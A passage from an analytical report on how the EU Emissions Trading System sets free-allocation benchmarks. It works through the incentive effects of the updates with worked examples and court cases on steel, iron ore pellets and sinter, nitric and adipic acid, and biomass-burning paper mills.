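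In the first update the balance was different. The European Commission's *Update of benchmark values for the years 2021–2025 of phase 4* (2021) gives the figures for every product, and 27 of those benchmarks were above the average and 25 below. The main reason for the shift is the higher maximum, as this table of the 52 products suggests:

| What determined the benchmark | 2021-2025 | 2026-2030 |
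|---|---|---|
| The leaders' own rate | 14 | 25 |
| The maximum rate | 29 | 20 |
| The minimum rate | 6 | 5 |
| The refinery benchmark | 3 | 2 |

(Soda ash is in the first row for both periods, and hot metal received the minimum cut in 2021-2025 under a special rule.) The first update followed the leading plants' performance, unaltered by the minimum or maximum cut, for only about a quarter of products, and the second did so for nearly half. Both fallback benchmarks received the maximum cut each time, though the Commission has since proposed a smaller maximum for them, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026).

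### Benchmarks that went up

Most companies expected the second update to reduce their free allocation, and on average it did. López Hernández puts the fall at more than 16 percent in 2026 compared with 2021. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania had asked the Commission to freeze the old values until the EU revised the whole directive. The Commission refused, and on 15 June 2026 the member states approved the new values by 17 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The EU published the Regulation two weeks later, almost six months into the period it covers.

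A freeze would not have helped everyone, because nine product benchmarks rose: soda ash, hydrogen, refinery products, aromatics, synthesis gas, plasterboard, roof tiles and two products in the PVC chain. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the increases a "mistake" in Argus' *EU ETS benchmarks largely unchanged in latest update* (2026), a report on the draft values.

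For refineries, at least, the increase follows from the formula. The average for their top ten percent had fallen by 1.51 percent a year up to 2016-2017, and the first update assumed that this would continue. Instead, the average barely changed over the next five years. That lowered the annual rate of decline since 2007-2008 to 1.07 percent, so the second update reduced the total cut from 22.7 to 21.3 percent. The benchmarks for aromatics and synthesis gas rose with the refinery benchmark. Hydrogen had also been tied to it until the 2023 directive separated them, and its own top ten percent had improved less since 2007-2008.

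The Commission had more choice over electricity. The starting values for 14 products include emissions from electricity, and the Commission included these in the new averages too. According to its announcement of the draft values, this raised the value of free allocation by around €4 billion over 2026-2030, which would be 50 million allowances at €80 each.

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch objects in *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026) that companies could be paid twice, since some governments already compensate them for the carbon cost in their electricity bills. It also criticises the gradual weakening of the draft over the preceding months. The Commission has the better argument on the calculation itself, because leaving electricity out of the new averages but not out of the starting values would have made the formula show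 a large improvement that no plant had made.

The objection applies more strongly to another rule. Since 2026, free allowances for these products have covered more than the fuel share of emissions. A 2024 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, made this change so that companies would not lose free allowances when they switched from fuel to electricity. Some of the allowances they now receive correspond to power station emissions, for which they never have to surrender allowances. Under the directive, national compensation should not cover costs that free allocation already covers. Whether companies are paid twice depends on how carefully governments adjust their payments.

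### Checking the data

For the 2011 benchmarks, industry associations collected the data voluntarily. For the updates, every operator that wants free allowances must report output, energy flows and emissions for each sub-installation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2019) also requires independent verification and a monitoring plan that the national authority has approved. Authorities did not have time to approve the plans before the first reports in 2019, so the verifiers assessed the plans instead.

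The Commission then ran its own checks on completeness and consistency, partly with automated tools. In the first update, it selected around 300 installations for closer review and asked the national authorities for those installations' data reports, verification reports and monitoring plans. It selected installations based on how likely each was to determine a benchmark, how many free allowances it received, and how the national authority had analysed its data.

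This is a sensible use of limited effort. If a leading clinker plant understates its emissions by 5 percent, it lowers the benchmark and every clinker plant in Europe loses some free allowances, whereas the same understatement by a plant in the middle of the curve leaves the benchmark unchanged. On a short curve, plants could lose a lot. An operator might understate its emissions by accident, for instance by assigning too much of a site's fuel to another product.

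Even with better data, the Commission has had to judge which plants to count. In the first update, it left out 5 of the 35 ammonia plants and 2 of the 6 sintered dolime plants, at least partly because it could not tell how much CO2 was emitted in making the intermediate products those plants had bought. In April 2026, two months before the second update became law, the draft benchmark for phenol and acetone rose by 26.6 percent, from about 0.173 to 0.219. The formula implies that the average for the top ten percent rose from about 0.20 to 0.233. The 2016-2017 curve for these chemicals had only seven plants. The 2026 Regulation lists phenol and acetone among the products for which the Commission excluded some plants, and the 2021 document does not, so the most likely explanation is that the Commission excluded one plant whose emissions appeared very low.

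### What a leader loses by improving

When a plant in the top ten percent cuts its emissions, it lowers its own future free allocation by an amount that depends on the update formula. The effect is larger on a benchmark curve with few installations.

The clinker curve for 2016-2017 had 191 plants, so about 19 made up the top ten percent. The curve for sintered dolime had four, and this calculation assumes that one plant determined the average. Suppose that a leading plant on each curve makes 1 million tonnes a year and cuts its emissions by 0.01 tonnes per tonne of product. (Real dolime plants are much smaller, but the proportions are the same at any size.) The formula for 2026-2030 multiplies any fall in the average by 20/14, or about 1.43, as long as the annual rate is within the limits.

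| | Curve of 191 plants | Curve of 4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the top ten percent | 19 | 1 |
| Allowances saved by the cut, per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in the average | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| Fall in the benchmark | 0.0008 | 0.0143 |
| Free allowances lost, per year | 752 | 14,286 |
| Net effect, per year | +9,248 | −4,286 |

At €80 per allowance, the clinker plant saves €800,000 a year and later loses about €60,000 of it, so the disincentive is small. The dolime plant loses €1.14 million a year, considerably more than it saves. Without the extension to the middle of the period, its loss would have equalled its savings. The extension projects the plant's improvement forward as a trend, so the plant loses allowances for further cuts that it hasn't made.

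Cutting emissions saves allowances from the first day, while the resulting loss of free allowances begins only in the next period. But only emissions in the data years affect the benchmark, so a sole leader has a reason to delay an improvement until those years are over. If the dolime plant made its improvement at the start of 2021, it would lose about 71,000 free allowances over 2026-2030. By waiting until January 2023, it would avoid that loss and give up only two years of savings, or 20,000 allowances. The clinker plant would also give up 20,000 allowances by waiting, but would avoid a loss of fewer than 4,000.

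The figures for sintered dolime are consistent with this arithmetic. Between the two updates, the leaders' average fell by 0.193 tonnes, from 1.441 to 1.248, and the benchmark fell by 0.244. If one plant was responsible for the whole change, its free allowances per tonne of dolime fell by more than its emissions did. But a different plant may have led the second curve, since the Commission excluded some dolime plants both times.

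Even on long curves, a large company can lose allowances overall by improving a leading plant, because the lower benchmark applies to all its plants. In the clinker example, the company loses 752 free allowances for every million tonnes it makes anywhere in the system. If its total output exceeds 13.3 million tonnes, it loses more allowances than it saves by improving that one plant. This output is about a tenth of all the clinker under the benchmark, so only the largest cement groups could be affected. They could avoid most of the loss by improving plants outside the top ten percent first.

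The limits on the annual rate sometimes remove the disincentive. For the 20 products at the maximum cut, the benchmark cannot fall further in that update, so a leader keeps everything it saves. The leading nitric acid plants have cut their emissions by 95 percent and could cut them to zero without lowering their benchmark for 2026-2030. Small improvements also do not affect the benchmark where the minimum cut applies. The disincentive is therefore strongest for the 25 products whose benchmarks follow their leaders' rate, especially those with only a few plants.

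## Steel: how the definition of a product decides who leads

Hot metal accounted for about 110 million free allowances in 2021, more than any other benchmark, according to the European Commission. The number a steelmaker receives depends partly on how well the leading plants perform and partly on which plants the Commission compares.

### Two routes to steel

In a blast furnace, coke (coal baked to drive off its volatile parts) and hot air turn iron ore into hot metal, which is rich in carbon. A basic oxygen furnace then burns off most of the carbon, leaving steel. An electric arc furnace usually melts scrap instead. Most of the CO2 from steelmaking comes from removing the oxygen in the ore, and scrap has already been through that step.

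For 2026-2030, a steelmaker gets 1.248 allowances per tonne of hot metal and 0.142 per tonne of carbon steel from an electric furnace. The first benchmark is measured per tonne of iron and the second per tonne of steel, but they have a similar scope. The hot metal benchmark includes the basic oxygen furnace, later refining and casting, so its allowances cover everything up to cast steel except the production of coke and prepared ore, which have their own benchmarks.

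Suppose a company makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year from 900,000 tonnes of hot metal and some scrap. Its blast furnace emits 1.495 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of hot metal, the output-weighted average in 2016-2017. The company then switches to an electric furnace whose emissions exactly match its benchmark. The table leaves out coke, prepared ore and the multiplier that has reduced free allocation for steel since 2026.

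| | Blast furnace | Electric furnace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 1,345,500 | 142,000 | −1,203,500 |
| Free allowances | 1,123,200 | 142,000 | −981,200 |
| Allowances to buy | 222,300 | 0 | −222,300 |

At €80 per allowance, the switch avoids emissions worth €96 million a year, but the company saves only €18 million because it also loses most of its free allowances. Separate benchmarks for lime kilns would have had the same effect. Under full auctioning, the company would save all €96 million.

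There are still good reasons to give the two routes separate benchmarks. Europe does not have enough scrap to make all its steel, and copper and other impurities make it hard to produce some grades, such as sheet for car bodies, from scrap. On a joint curve, electric furnaces would fill the top ten percent and their owners would receive large surpluses. Companies already recycle most scrap, so much of the money from these surpluses would probably go into bidding up its price. The argument is weaker for reinforcing bars and other simple products, which builders can buy from either route. Separate benchmarks for these products are hard to reconcile with the principle of one product, one benchmark.

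### Why the hot metal leaders did not improve

The table shows three steel benchmarks over both updates, in tonnes of CO2 or allowances per tonne of product.

| | Hot metal | Sintered ore, later agglomerated iron ore | Carbon steel from electric furnaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.328 | 0.171 | 0.283 |
| Top-ten-percent average, 2016-2017 | 1.331 | 0.163 | 0.209 |
| Benchmark, 2021-2025 | 1.288 | 0.157 | 0.215 |
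| Top-ten-percent average, 2021-2022 | 1.360 | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| Benchmark, 2026-2030 | 1.248 | 0.086 | 0.142 |

The leading electric furnaces more than halved their emissions per tonne. This figure includes emissions from generating their electricity, so a cleaner power supply may explain part of the fall. Emissions per tonne rose slightly at the leading hot metal plants, but their benchmark still fell by the minimum cut each time. A plant that emits 1.360 tonnes per tonne of hot metal, the latest average for the leaders, now has to buy allowances for 8 percent of its emissions.

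EU law fixed the reduction rate for the hot metal benchmark at 0.2 percent a year for the first update, regardless of the data. Carbon Market Watch's *Waste gases from steel worse for the climate than coal* (2018) objected that steelmaking would take another 500 years to decarbonise at this rate. The special rule made no difference, because the leaders had not improved and the ordinary minimum was also 0.2 percent. The 500-year figure also assumes that emissions fall at the same rate as the benchmark, but the benchmark only determines how many allowances are free.

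The lack of measured progress may partly be due to the starting value of 1.328, which was an estimate from technical literature. If the best plants actually emitted more than that in 2007-2008, they may have improved a good deal just to reach it by 2016-2017. Such an estimate can also exaggerate progress. This may have happened with coke, whose starting value also came from literature and was twice the leaders' average in 2016-2017.

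EUROFER, the European steelmakers' association, called the hot metal benchmark technically unachievable, as SteelOrbis' *European steelmakers to seek national ruling on free carbon allowances* reported. Later data make that doubtful. The Commission counted 25 plants in the first update, so the top ten percent, which averaged 1.331, was two or three plants, and at least one of them probably emitted less than the benchmark of 1.328. But the median plant emitted 1.443, so the complaint makes more sense if it describes EUROFER's typical member.

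Chemistry also limits how far a blast furnace can cut its emissions. Removing the oxygen from ore with carbon releases around 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of iron, not counting emissions from the fuel needed to heat and melt it. Companies have been reducing blast furnace fuel use for generations, and further large cuts in emissions probably require a different process or carbon capture.

The rise from 1.331 to 1.360 is small enough to have come from changes in how the Commission counted exported heat or in which plants it left out.

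### Who pays for the furnace's gas

A blast furnace gives off a gas that contains carbon monoxide and can be burned as a low-grade fuel. Burning it releases about 260 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, more than four times as much as natural gas. Steelmakers use some of the gas to heat the air for the furnace and often pipe the rest to a power plant, which may belong to another company.

The power plant has to surrender allowances for all the CO2 it emits, and electricity producers generally get none free. If the system attributed all this CO2 to the power plant, the operator would have little reason to take the steelmaker's gas. Attributing it all to the steelmaker would give the power plant a fuel that counted as carbon-free.

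The Commission splits the emissions from waste gas between electricity and hot metal by calculating how much natural gas would have generated the same electricity. Power plants convert waste gas into electricity less efficiently than natural gas, so one terajoule of waste gas replaces only 0.667 terajoules of natural gas. At 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, that much natural gas would emit 37.4 tonnes. The Commission attributes this amount to the electricity and the rest to the hot metal.

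When a furnace exports 3 gigajoules of gas for each tonne of hot metal, the power plant that burns the gas emits 0.78 tonnes of CO2. Of this, 0.11 tonnes count towards electricity and 0.67 towards hot metal, so about half of a typical furnace's benchmarked emissions can come from another company's power plant. The power company surrenders all 0.78 allowances, while the steelmaker holds the free allowances for hot metal. If the steelmaker hands over 0.67 allowances with the gas, or charges correspondingly less for it, the power company is no worse off than with natural gas. The companies have to negotiate this transfer or discount themselves.

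Steelmakers lobbied for years for more generous treatment, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU’s highest court rebuffs industry claim for more pollution freebies* (2016). The directive gave them some support, since it ruled out free allowances for electricity but made an exception for waste gases. Eight operators in Sweden, including the steelmaker SSAB, challenged the treatment of waste gases and the hot metal benchmark, which they thought overestimated how well plants performed.

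InforMEA's *Borealis AB v. Naturvårdsverket* summarises the EU Court of Justice's 2016 ruling. The Court accepted the benchmark because the Commission had checked that the benchmark's starting point reflected the most efficient techniques and had used reference documents where plant data were unusable. It also let the Commission exclude electricity generators' emissions when calculating the limit on free allowances. However, it allowed free allowances under the heat benchmark for burning waste gas to supply district heating.

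The treatment of electricity seems reasonable. Free allowances for the remaining 0.11 tonnes would have favoured power plants that burn waste gas over those that burn natural gas, although both sell the same electricity.

Steelmakers can also flare the gas, burning it without using the energy. The Commission had planned to stop giving free allowances for flaring but postponed the change until 2026 after the industry lobbied, as EurActiv's *Steel industry moulds EU carbon market to its advantage* (2018) reported. Carbon Market Watch called this a subsidy for flaring, and it was one in the sense that the benchmark included allowances for the carbon in the gas even if the plant wasted the gas. But a plant that flared did not get more allowances than one that exported its gas. In the example above, it would have lost both the deduction of 0.11 tonnes and the income from the gas.

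### Pellets and sinter in court

Fine iron ore would clog a blast furnace, so producers first bake it into larger pieces. Sinter plants, usually at steelworks, fuse the ore with coke dust and recycled waste into a porous cake. Pellet plants roll finely ground, richer ore into balls and harden them. Making sinter emits six to seven times as much CO2 per tonne as making pellets, according to the consultants who helped design the benchmarks. They recommended a product benchmark for sinter only, and the heat and fuel benchmarks for pellets.

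One plant, Tata Steel's works at IJmuiden in the Netherlands, did not fit this scheme because it made both sinter and pellets for its own blast furnaces. EUROFER proposed counting the two together, the consultants advised against it, and the Commission followed EUROFER. Because making pellets emits so little, including IJmuiden lowered the benchmark for every sinter plant in the EU.

ArcelorMittal, a competitor with sinter plants, challenged the decision in *ArcelorMittal Atlantique et Lorraine* (case C-80/16). It argued that IJmuiden had two distinct units and that a pellet unit should not be included in a curve for sinter. Without IJmuiden, the benchmark would have been higher and ArcelorMittal would have received more free allowances.

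The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in July 2017, though it accepted that pellets and sinter "cannot generally be substituted for one another". The Commission had described IJmuiden as the only steelworks in the EU to combine them in a mixture that fed the furnaces directly. The Court found that this mixture could replace sinter, so the pellet unit was one of the processes linked to making it. Leaving the plant out would have gone against the directive's aim of encouraging efficient techniques and substitutes. The Court also gave the Commission broad discretion over technical questions like this one.

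LKAB, a mining company owned by the Swedish state, concluded that if pellets from IJmuiden belonged under the sinter benchmark, so did its own. In 2019, Sweden proposed moving three LKAB plants to that benchmark, but the Commission refused. If a pellet plant emits about 0.04 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of pellets, a benchmark of 0.157 leaves it with 117,000 surplus allowances for every million tonnes it makes, worth €9.4 million at €80 each. MLex's *Swedish miner LKAB loses ETS permits court dispute against EU Commission* (2025) gives this surplus as the Commission's reason for refusing.

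The EU General Court's *Luossavaara-Kiirunavaara AB v European Commission* (2023) records both sides' arguments. LKAB said that its Malmberget plant and the IJmuiden pellet unit were the same model from the same supplier, and that Tata did not mix its pellets with sinter before loading them into the furnace. European blast furnaces routinely used both materials in varying proportions, and some had run entirely on pellets for a time. The Commission replied that switching required substantial adjustments, and that sinter plants used poorer ore and recycled waste that pellet plants could not use.

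The General Court sided with the Commission. It thought the differences were large enough to make the refusal defensible, and it treated IJmuiden as a different case because it was part of an integrated steelworks. LKAB appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Luossavaara-Kiirunavaara v Commission* (2025). According to the official heading of that judgment, encouraging lower emissions is a general objective and does not create an obligation to achieve a particular result.

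LKAB had the stronger argument about IJmuiden. If the pellets and machines were the same, being next to a steelworks did not make them any cleaner or easier to use. But the judges were deciding only whether the Commission had made an obvious error, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it had drawn the best boundary.

According to the judgment, the original sinter curve had about 30 plants, so about three made up the top ten percent. If that boundary had included LKAB's three plants, they would have been the three best. The entire leading group would have changed, even though every plant's emissions stayed the same.

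### The 2024 definition of iron ore

The European Commission gave pellet makers what they wanted while the LKAB case was still under appeal. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/873* (2024) replaced "sintered ore" with "agglomerated iron ore" and removed the list of sinter equipment from the definition. The change was meant to encourage low-carbon ways of preparing ore and took effect for most plants in 2026.

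The average for the top ten percent then fell from 0.163 to 0.024. Sinter plants had taken nine years to lower it from 0.171 to 0.163, so the new leaders are almost certainly pellet plants. The benchmark fell only to 0.086 because the maximum cut was 50 percent. If sinter plants had been ranked on their own curve and the leaders had continued to improve at their earlier pace, the formula would have given about 0.153.

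An average sinter plant emitted 0.248 tonnes per tonne in 2016-2017. At that level, the old benchmark covered 63 percent of its emissions and the new one covers 35 percent, before the multiplier for steel is applied. The industry can fairly object that the benchmark compares unlike processes. LKAB makes most of its pellets from magnetite, an ore that releases heat as it oxidises in the furnace and so needs less fuel. Grinding and enriching the ore takes electricity, which this benchmark does not count. A sinter plant's owner cannot gain the advantage of magnetite by managing the plant better. A steelworks that closes its sinter plant also has to find another use for its iron-bearing dust.

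These objections show that the new average is a poor measure of how well anyone runs a sinter plant, but they don't justify a separate sinter benchmark, because a steelmaker can also cut emissions by using less sinter and more pellets. Under the old rules, an average sinter plant had to buy 0.091 allowances per tonne, at a cost of €7. If the fallback benchmarks roughly covered a pellet plant's emissions, carbon costs favoured pellets by the same €7. With a shared benchmark, the sinter plant pays €13 and the pellet plant has €4 of allowances to sell. This gap of about €17 matches the real difference in emissions, more than half of which was hidden by the narrow definition.

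It is less clear how far steelmakers will respond. Evidence from the LKAB case suggests they can change the mixture, but only after test runs and new arrangements for moving materials. Because LKAB is Europe's main pellet producer, the shared benchmark may for a while raise its profits more than it helps the climate.

### Direct reduction earns the benchmark but does not lower it

A direct reduction plant uses natural gas or hydrogen to remove the oxygen from solid ore, producing sponge iron that an electric furnace can melt into steel. The 2024 Regulation added sponge iron to the hot metal benchmark to treat the newer technology the same as blast furnaces. It also removed steel made from sponge iron from the electric-furnace benchmarks, to avoid allocating free allowances twice.

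This largely solves the problem in the first example. A company that replaces a blast furnace with direct reduction keeps 1.248 allowances per tonne of iron and saves the full carbon cost of the emissions it avoids. If it uses hydrogen made with clean electricity, it can sell most of those allowances.

For 2026-2030, however, a provision of the directive required the European Commission to leave direct reduction out of the top-ten-percent average. The hot metal curve has so few plants that including one direct reduction plant could lower the benchmark substantially. Suppose three plants make up the top ten percent, two emitting 1.360 tonnes each and the third a direct reduction plant emitting 0.5. Their average would be 1.073, and the formula would give a benchmark of 0.964 instead of 1.248. Every blast furnace would lose 0.284 allowances, or €23, per tonne of hot metal.

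Sinter plants received no such protection from pellets. The difference has some justification, since the companies that would build direct reduction plants mostly own blast furnaces too. If the new plants counted towards the benchmark, a company with 10 million tonnes of blast-furnace output could lose 2.8 million free allowances a year by building one, which would give it a strong reason to wait for a competitor to build first. But because they are excluded, the hot metal benchmark still reflects the best blast furnaces rather than the best way of making iron.

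The wider definition puts scrap at a new disadvantage. A plant that makes sponge iron with natural gas and emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of iron has a surplus of 0.75 allowances, worth €60. An electric furnace melting scrap gets 0.142 allowances per tonne of carbon steel, so its surplus could not exceed €11 even if it emitted nothing. Where either material would do, free allocation now favours sponge iron, despite its higher emissions. The multiplier for steel will reduce this advantage each year until it disappears in 2034.

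## Nitric acid: deep cuts and surplus allowances

Europe's nitric acid plants cut their emissions by about 90 percent in roughly ten years, while the leading blast furnaces hardly improved. Nitric acid is used mainly to make fertilisers, and producing it releases nitrous oxide (N2O). In Phase 3, the trading system counted one tonne of N2O as 298 tonnes of CO2.

### How catalysts remove the gas

A nitric acid plant passes ammonia and air over precious-metal gauzes, which act as a catalyst. Most of the ammonia turns into nitrogen monoxide, which reacts with oxygen and water to form the acid. Some of the ammonia becomes nitrous oxide instead, and the amount tends to rise as the gauzes age. Scholz and Nickel (2022) give a typical rate of 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid for a medium-pressure plant without controls, in *Handbook on N2O Mitigation Experience in Germany/Europe*. That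 is equivalent to about 2.1 tonnes of CO2, more than an average blast furnace emits per tonne of hot metal.

A nitric acid plant can destroy its nitrous oxide by-product without changing what it makes. A secondary catalyst sits in a basket just below the gauzes, where the gas is hotter than 800°C, and breaks the nitrous oxide down into nitrogen and oxygen. It usually removes 80 to 90 percent. A tertiary system treats the waste gas at the end of the process and can remove up to 99 percent, but costs more to build and run.

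Both methods are cheap. Scholz and Nickel cite a middle estimate of €0.89 per tonne of CO2 equivalent for a secondary catalyst and €3.18 for a tertiary system, with high estimates of €8.81 and €11.15. According to *Impacts of the Allocation Mechanism Under the Third Phase* (Eichhammer, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2018), allowances cost only €5 to €6 for about seven years before 2018. Even at that price, a secondary catalyst would normally have paid for itself.

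Adding a tertiary system costs more per tonne avoided at a plant that already has a secondary catalyst. If the catalyst removes 85 percent of the nitrous oxide, the new system has only 15 percent left to destroy. For the same total cost, each tonne avoided is then almost seven times as expensive, or about €21 on the middle estimate. The system would not have been worth installing at an allowance price of €6, but it is at €80.

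### When emissions fell

The trading system did not cover nitrous oxide at first. The Netherlands applied to include its nitric acid plants for 2008-2012, according to a European Commission decision on monitoring the gas, and the UK also opted in early. The UK government planned to give its plants free allowances for 1.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, although it expected them to emit only 0.42 kilograms per tonne by the end of 2012. All nitric and adipic acid plants joined in 2013.

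Emissions from European nitric acid plants fell from 41 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2006 to 4.3 million in 2016-2017, according to Scholz and Nickel. Lower output contributed at the start, according to Process Engineering's *Chemical plant changes drive down EU emissions* (2008), but it explains little of the overall decline. Industry figures obtained by Eichhammer and colleagues indicate that emissions per tonne of acid also fell by a factor of ten after 2005, mostly before 2013.

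The EU's emissions registry can't be used to confirm the timing, because most plants only began reporting their nitrous oxide emissions in 2013. But German figures are consistent with that timing, as nitrous oxide emissions from the country's nitric and adipic acid plants fell from 23.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 1990 to 1.0 million in 2012.

### Permits, credits and the carbon price

EU pollution law required existing factories to meet standards based on the best available techniques by October 2007. For most existing nitric acid plants, this meant emitting no more than 1.85 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Many countries did not enforce the deadline.

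From 2008 to 2012, plants could also earn credits under Joint Implementation, a scheme set up by the Kyoto Protocol. A plant received one credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent it kept its emissions below an agreed baseline. Companies in the trading system could surrender a limited number of these credits instead of allowances, so the carbon price was already helping to pay for cuts at plants that had not yet joined. The EU had 44 Joint Implementation projects for nitrous oxide, 41 of them at nitric acid plants.

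The plans for an Ineos plant near Cologne make it possible to separate the effects of permits and credits. The concentrations are approximate.

| Date | Change | Nitrous oxide in waste gas afterwards (mg/m³) | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2007 | No controls | 2,000-2,800 | None |
| June 2007 | Secondary catalyst | 450 | Permit limit of 800 from January 2008 |
| December 2008 | Better secondary catalyst | 300 | Credits |
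| July 2010 | Tertiary system | 50 | Credits and expected entry into the trading system |

The permit limit prompted about four-fifths of the cut at this plant. Scholz and Nickel nevertheless conclude that carbon markets triggered the significant reductions. They point to Germany's total nitrous oxide emissions, which dropped in two large steps when adipic acid plants installed controls. But those plants installed their first controls in the 1990s, before Europe had a carbon market, so this evidence can support their conclusion only for later cuts.

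Credits probably mattered more where permits were lax. France let nitric acid plants use a baseline of 2.5 kilograms per tonne of acid unless their permits were stricter. A plant that cut its emissions from 7 kilograms per tonne to 0.5 would have earned credits for only 2 of those 6.5 kilograms. Even so, credits at about €3 each would have covered the cost of a secondary catalyst, based on the middle estimate.

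International comparisons also suggest that policy made a difference and that cheap catalysts alone were not enough to cut emissions. Jörß, Ludig and Schneider (2023), in *Mitigation potentials for emissions of nitrous oxide from chemical industry*, report average nitrous oxide emissions of 8 to 9 kilograms per tonne of nitric acid in Russia and Trinidad and Tobago, which had no effective climate policy for the gas. The averages in Western Europe and South Korea were 0.5 kilograms or less.

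The effect of the benchmark is harder to isolate. Companies had known since about 2008 that their plants would join the system. Eichhammer and colleagues suggest that the debate about benchmarks may have influenced companies' decisions, but then conclude that the improvement "certainly benefitted" from it. Their industry figures and interviews don't justify that certainty, because this evidence can't separate the effect of an expected benchmark from that of an expected carbon price. The same study found no comparable improvement in clinker, hot metal or ammonia, which also had benchmarks but no equally cheap way to cut emissions.

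The benchmark removed one reason to delay installing a catalyst, because a plant that installed one in 2009 did not lose free allowances from 2013 by doing so.

### Ten allowances for every tonne emitted

The Commission based the first benchmark on 2007-2008, before most of the cuts. A curve of 83 plants gave a top-ten-percent average of 0.36 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of acid, and the final value was 0.302. By 2016-2017 the leaders' average was down to 0.038. The maximum reduction rate then kept the benchmarks for both nitric and adipic acid far above the leaders' emissions:

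| Per tonne of acid | Nitric, 2021-2025 | Nitric, 2026-2030 | Adipic, 2021-2025 | Adipic, 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.230 | 0.151 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Top-ten-percent average | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Surplus allowances at that average | 0.192 | 0.136 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| Value at €80 per allowance | €15 | €11 | €144 | €85 |

A nitric acid plant whose emissions per tonne of acid match the latest average for the top ten percent of installations gets ten allowances for every tonne it emits. If it makes 500,000 tonnes of acid a year, it can sell its 68,000 surplus allowances for €5.4 million (before the multiplier for goods covered by CBAM, the carbon charge on imports).

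The update formula needed some limit for nitric acid. The leading plants cut their emissions by 95 percent in 14 years, and projecting that rate over 20 years gives a cut of 136 percent and a benchmark below zero. The same would happen for any product whose leaders had improved by more than 70 percent. But the law could have set the limit at the leaders' actual average instead of at half the starting value.

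In the first update, even ordinary plants had a surplus. The median nitric acid plant emitted 0.184 tonnes per tonne of acid in 2016-2017, well below the benchmark of 0.230. At least four of the five adipic acid plants were also below theirs. The European Commission's totals allow a comparison for each sector:

| | Nitric acid | Adipic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary free allocation, 2021 | 4.61 million | 1.47 million |
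| Average yearly emissions, 2016-2017 (tonnes) | 4.30 million | 0.86 million |
| Allocation as a share of those emissions | 107% | 171% |
| Benchmark as a share of average emissions per tonne of acid | 112% | 186% |

The third row compares different years, so changes in output affect it. The last row avoids this by comparing the 2021-2025 benchmark with the sector's output-weighted emissions intensity in 2016-2017. By both measures, both sectors received more than they had needed in those years. Plants that cut their emissions further before 2021 had an even larger surplus.

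The nitric acid sector's overall surplus has probably shrunk or disappeared since 2026, although the plants with the lowest emissions still have plenty of spare allowances to sell. The new benchmark is equivalent to about 0.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, close to the upper end of the national averages that Jörß and colleagues found in Western Europe in 2020.

### Payment for cuts already made

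At €80 per allowance, a nitric acid plant at the leaders' 2016-2017 average had a net carbon cost €13 lower per tonne of acid than a plant at the sector average. Full auctioning would have produced the same difference, as with the two cement plants, so the surplus is not an extra reward for being clean.

The surplus also did not strengthen companies' incentive to cut another tonne. This was true even of companies that expected the surplus when they ordered their catalysts, because they would have received the same free allowances without them.

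Most of the surplus in Phase 3 went to plants that had already cut their emissions. The Cologne plant earned 684,050 credits by the end of 2012 and then received 914,487 surplus allowances from 2013 to 2020, although its last planned improvement dated from 2010. The UK government anticipated such surpluses in its impact assessment, where it valued the Phase 3 allowances British plants would receive beyond their needs at £17.3 million.

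An adipic acid plant in Krefeld-Uerdingen, Germany, is an even clearer case. In 1994, it began burning off its nitrous oxide in a unit that worked very well, but the gas escaped when the unit was out of service, which was 10 to 15 percent of the year. The operator, LANXESS, planned a second unit in 2006 with the credits in mind. The second unit cost about €10 million and earned 3.245 million credits, so a price of just over €3 per credit would have covered its construction. The plant then received 1.538 million surplus allowances in Phase 3.

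The leading nitric acid plants also made new cuts, more than halving their remaining emissions between 2016-2017 and 2021-2022. Higher allowance prices are a more likely cause than the surplus, because they made it worthwhile to destroy the last of the nitrous oxide.

The carbon price also gives operators a reason to keep existing abatement equipment running. American adipic acid plants averaged 40 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid in 2020, compared with 2 to 4 kilograms or less in the EU and South Korea. Jörß and colleagues attribute the higher American emissions to poor operation of the available equipment. Making a tonne of adipic acid produces about 300 kilograms of nitrous oxide, so a plant would emit 40 kilograms if its controls were out of service 13 percent of the time. In the EU, those emissions would cost more than €800 per tonne of acid at €80 per allowance, regardless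 of how many free allowances the plant had.

The surplus will last longer for adipic acid than for nitric acid. CBAM covers nitric acid, so the multiplier that reduces free allocation applies to it. The leading plants need only a tenth of their benchmark allocation, so at the current benchmark they would keep a shrinking surplus until free allocation ends in 2034. CBAM does not cover adipic acid, and the trade publication Refindustry reports that the EU has announced no end date for free allocation in such sectors.

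## Paper, heat and fuel: when the leaders burn biomass

A paper mill can reach the top of its benchmark curve because it has bark and waste wood to burn, whereas nitric acid plants did so with equipment that any competitor could buy. The trading system counts the CO2 from biomass as zero if the fuel meets EU sustainability rules. The reasoning is that growing plants took the carbon out of the air, and that national greenhouse gas accounts record any loss of forest carbon where the trees grew. When burned, wood emits about 112 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, twice as much as natural gas.

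### Two newsprint mills

Newsprint mills use heat mainly to dry the wet sheet. Suppose one mill uses 4 gigajoules of steam per tonne of paper, from a gas boiler that is 90 percent efficient, and so emits 0.249 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of paper. A second mill has old dryers and uses 6 gigajoules, but it burns bark, so its emissions count as zero. The second mill ranks ahead of the first on the benchmark curve despite using 50 percent more heat. At the 2026-2030 benchmark of 0.149, it can sell 0.149 allowances for every tonne of paper, worth €12 at €80 each. The more efficient mill has to buy 0.100 allowances per tonne, for €8.

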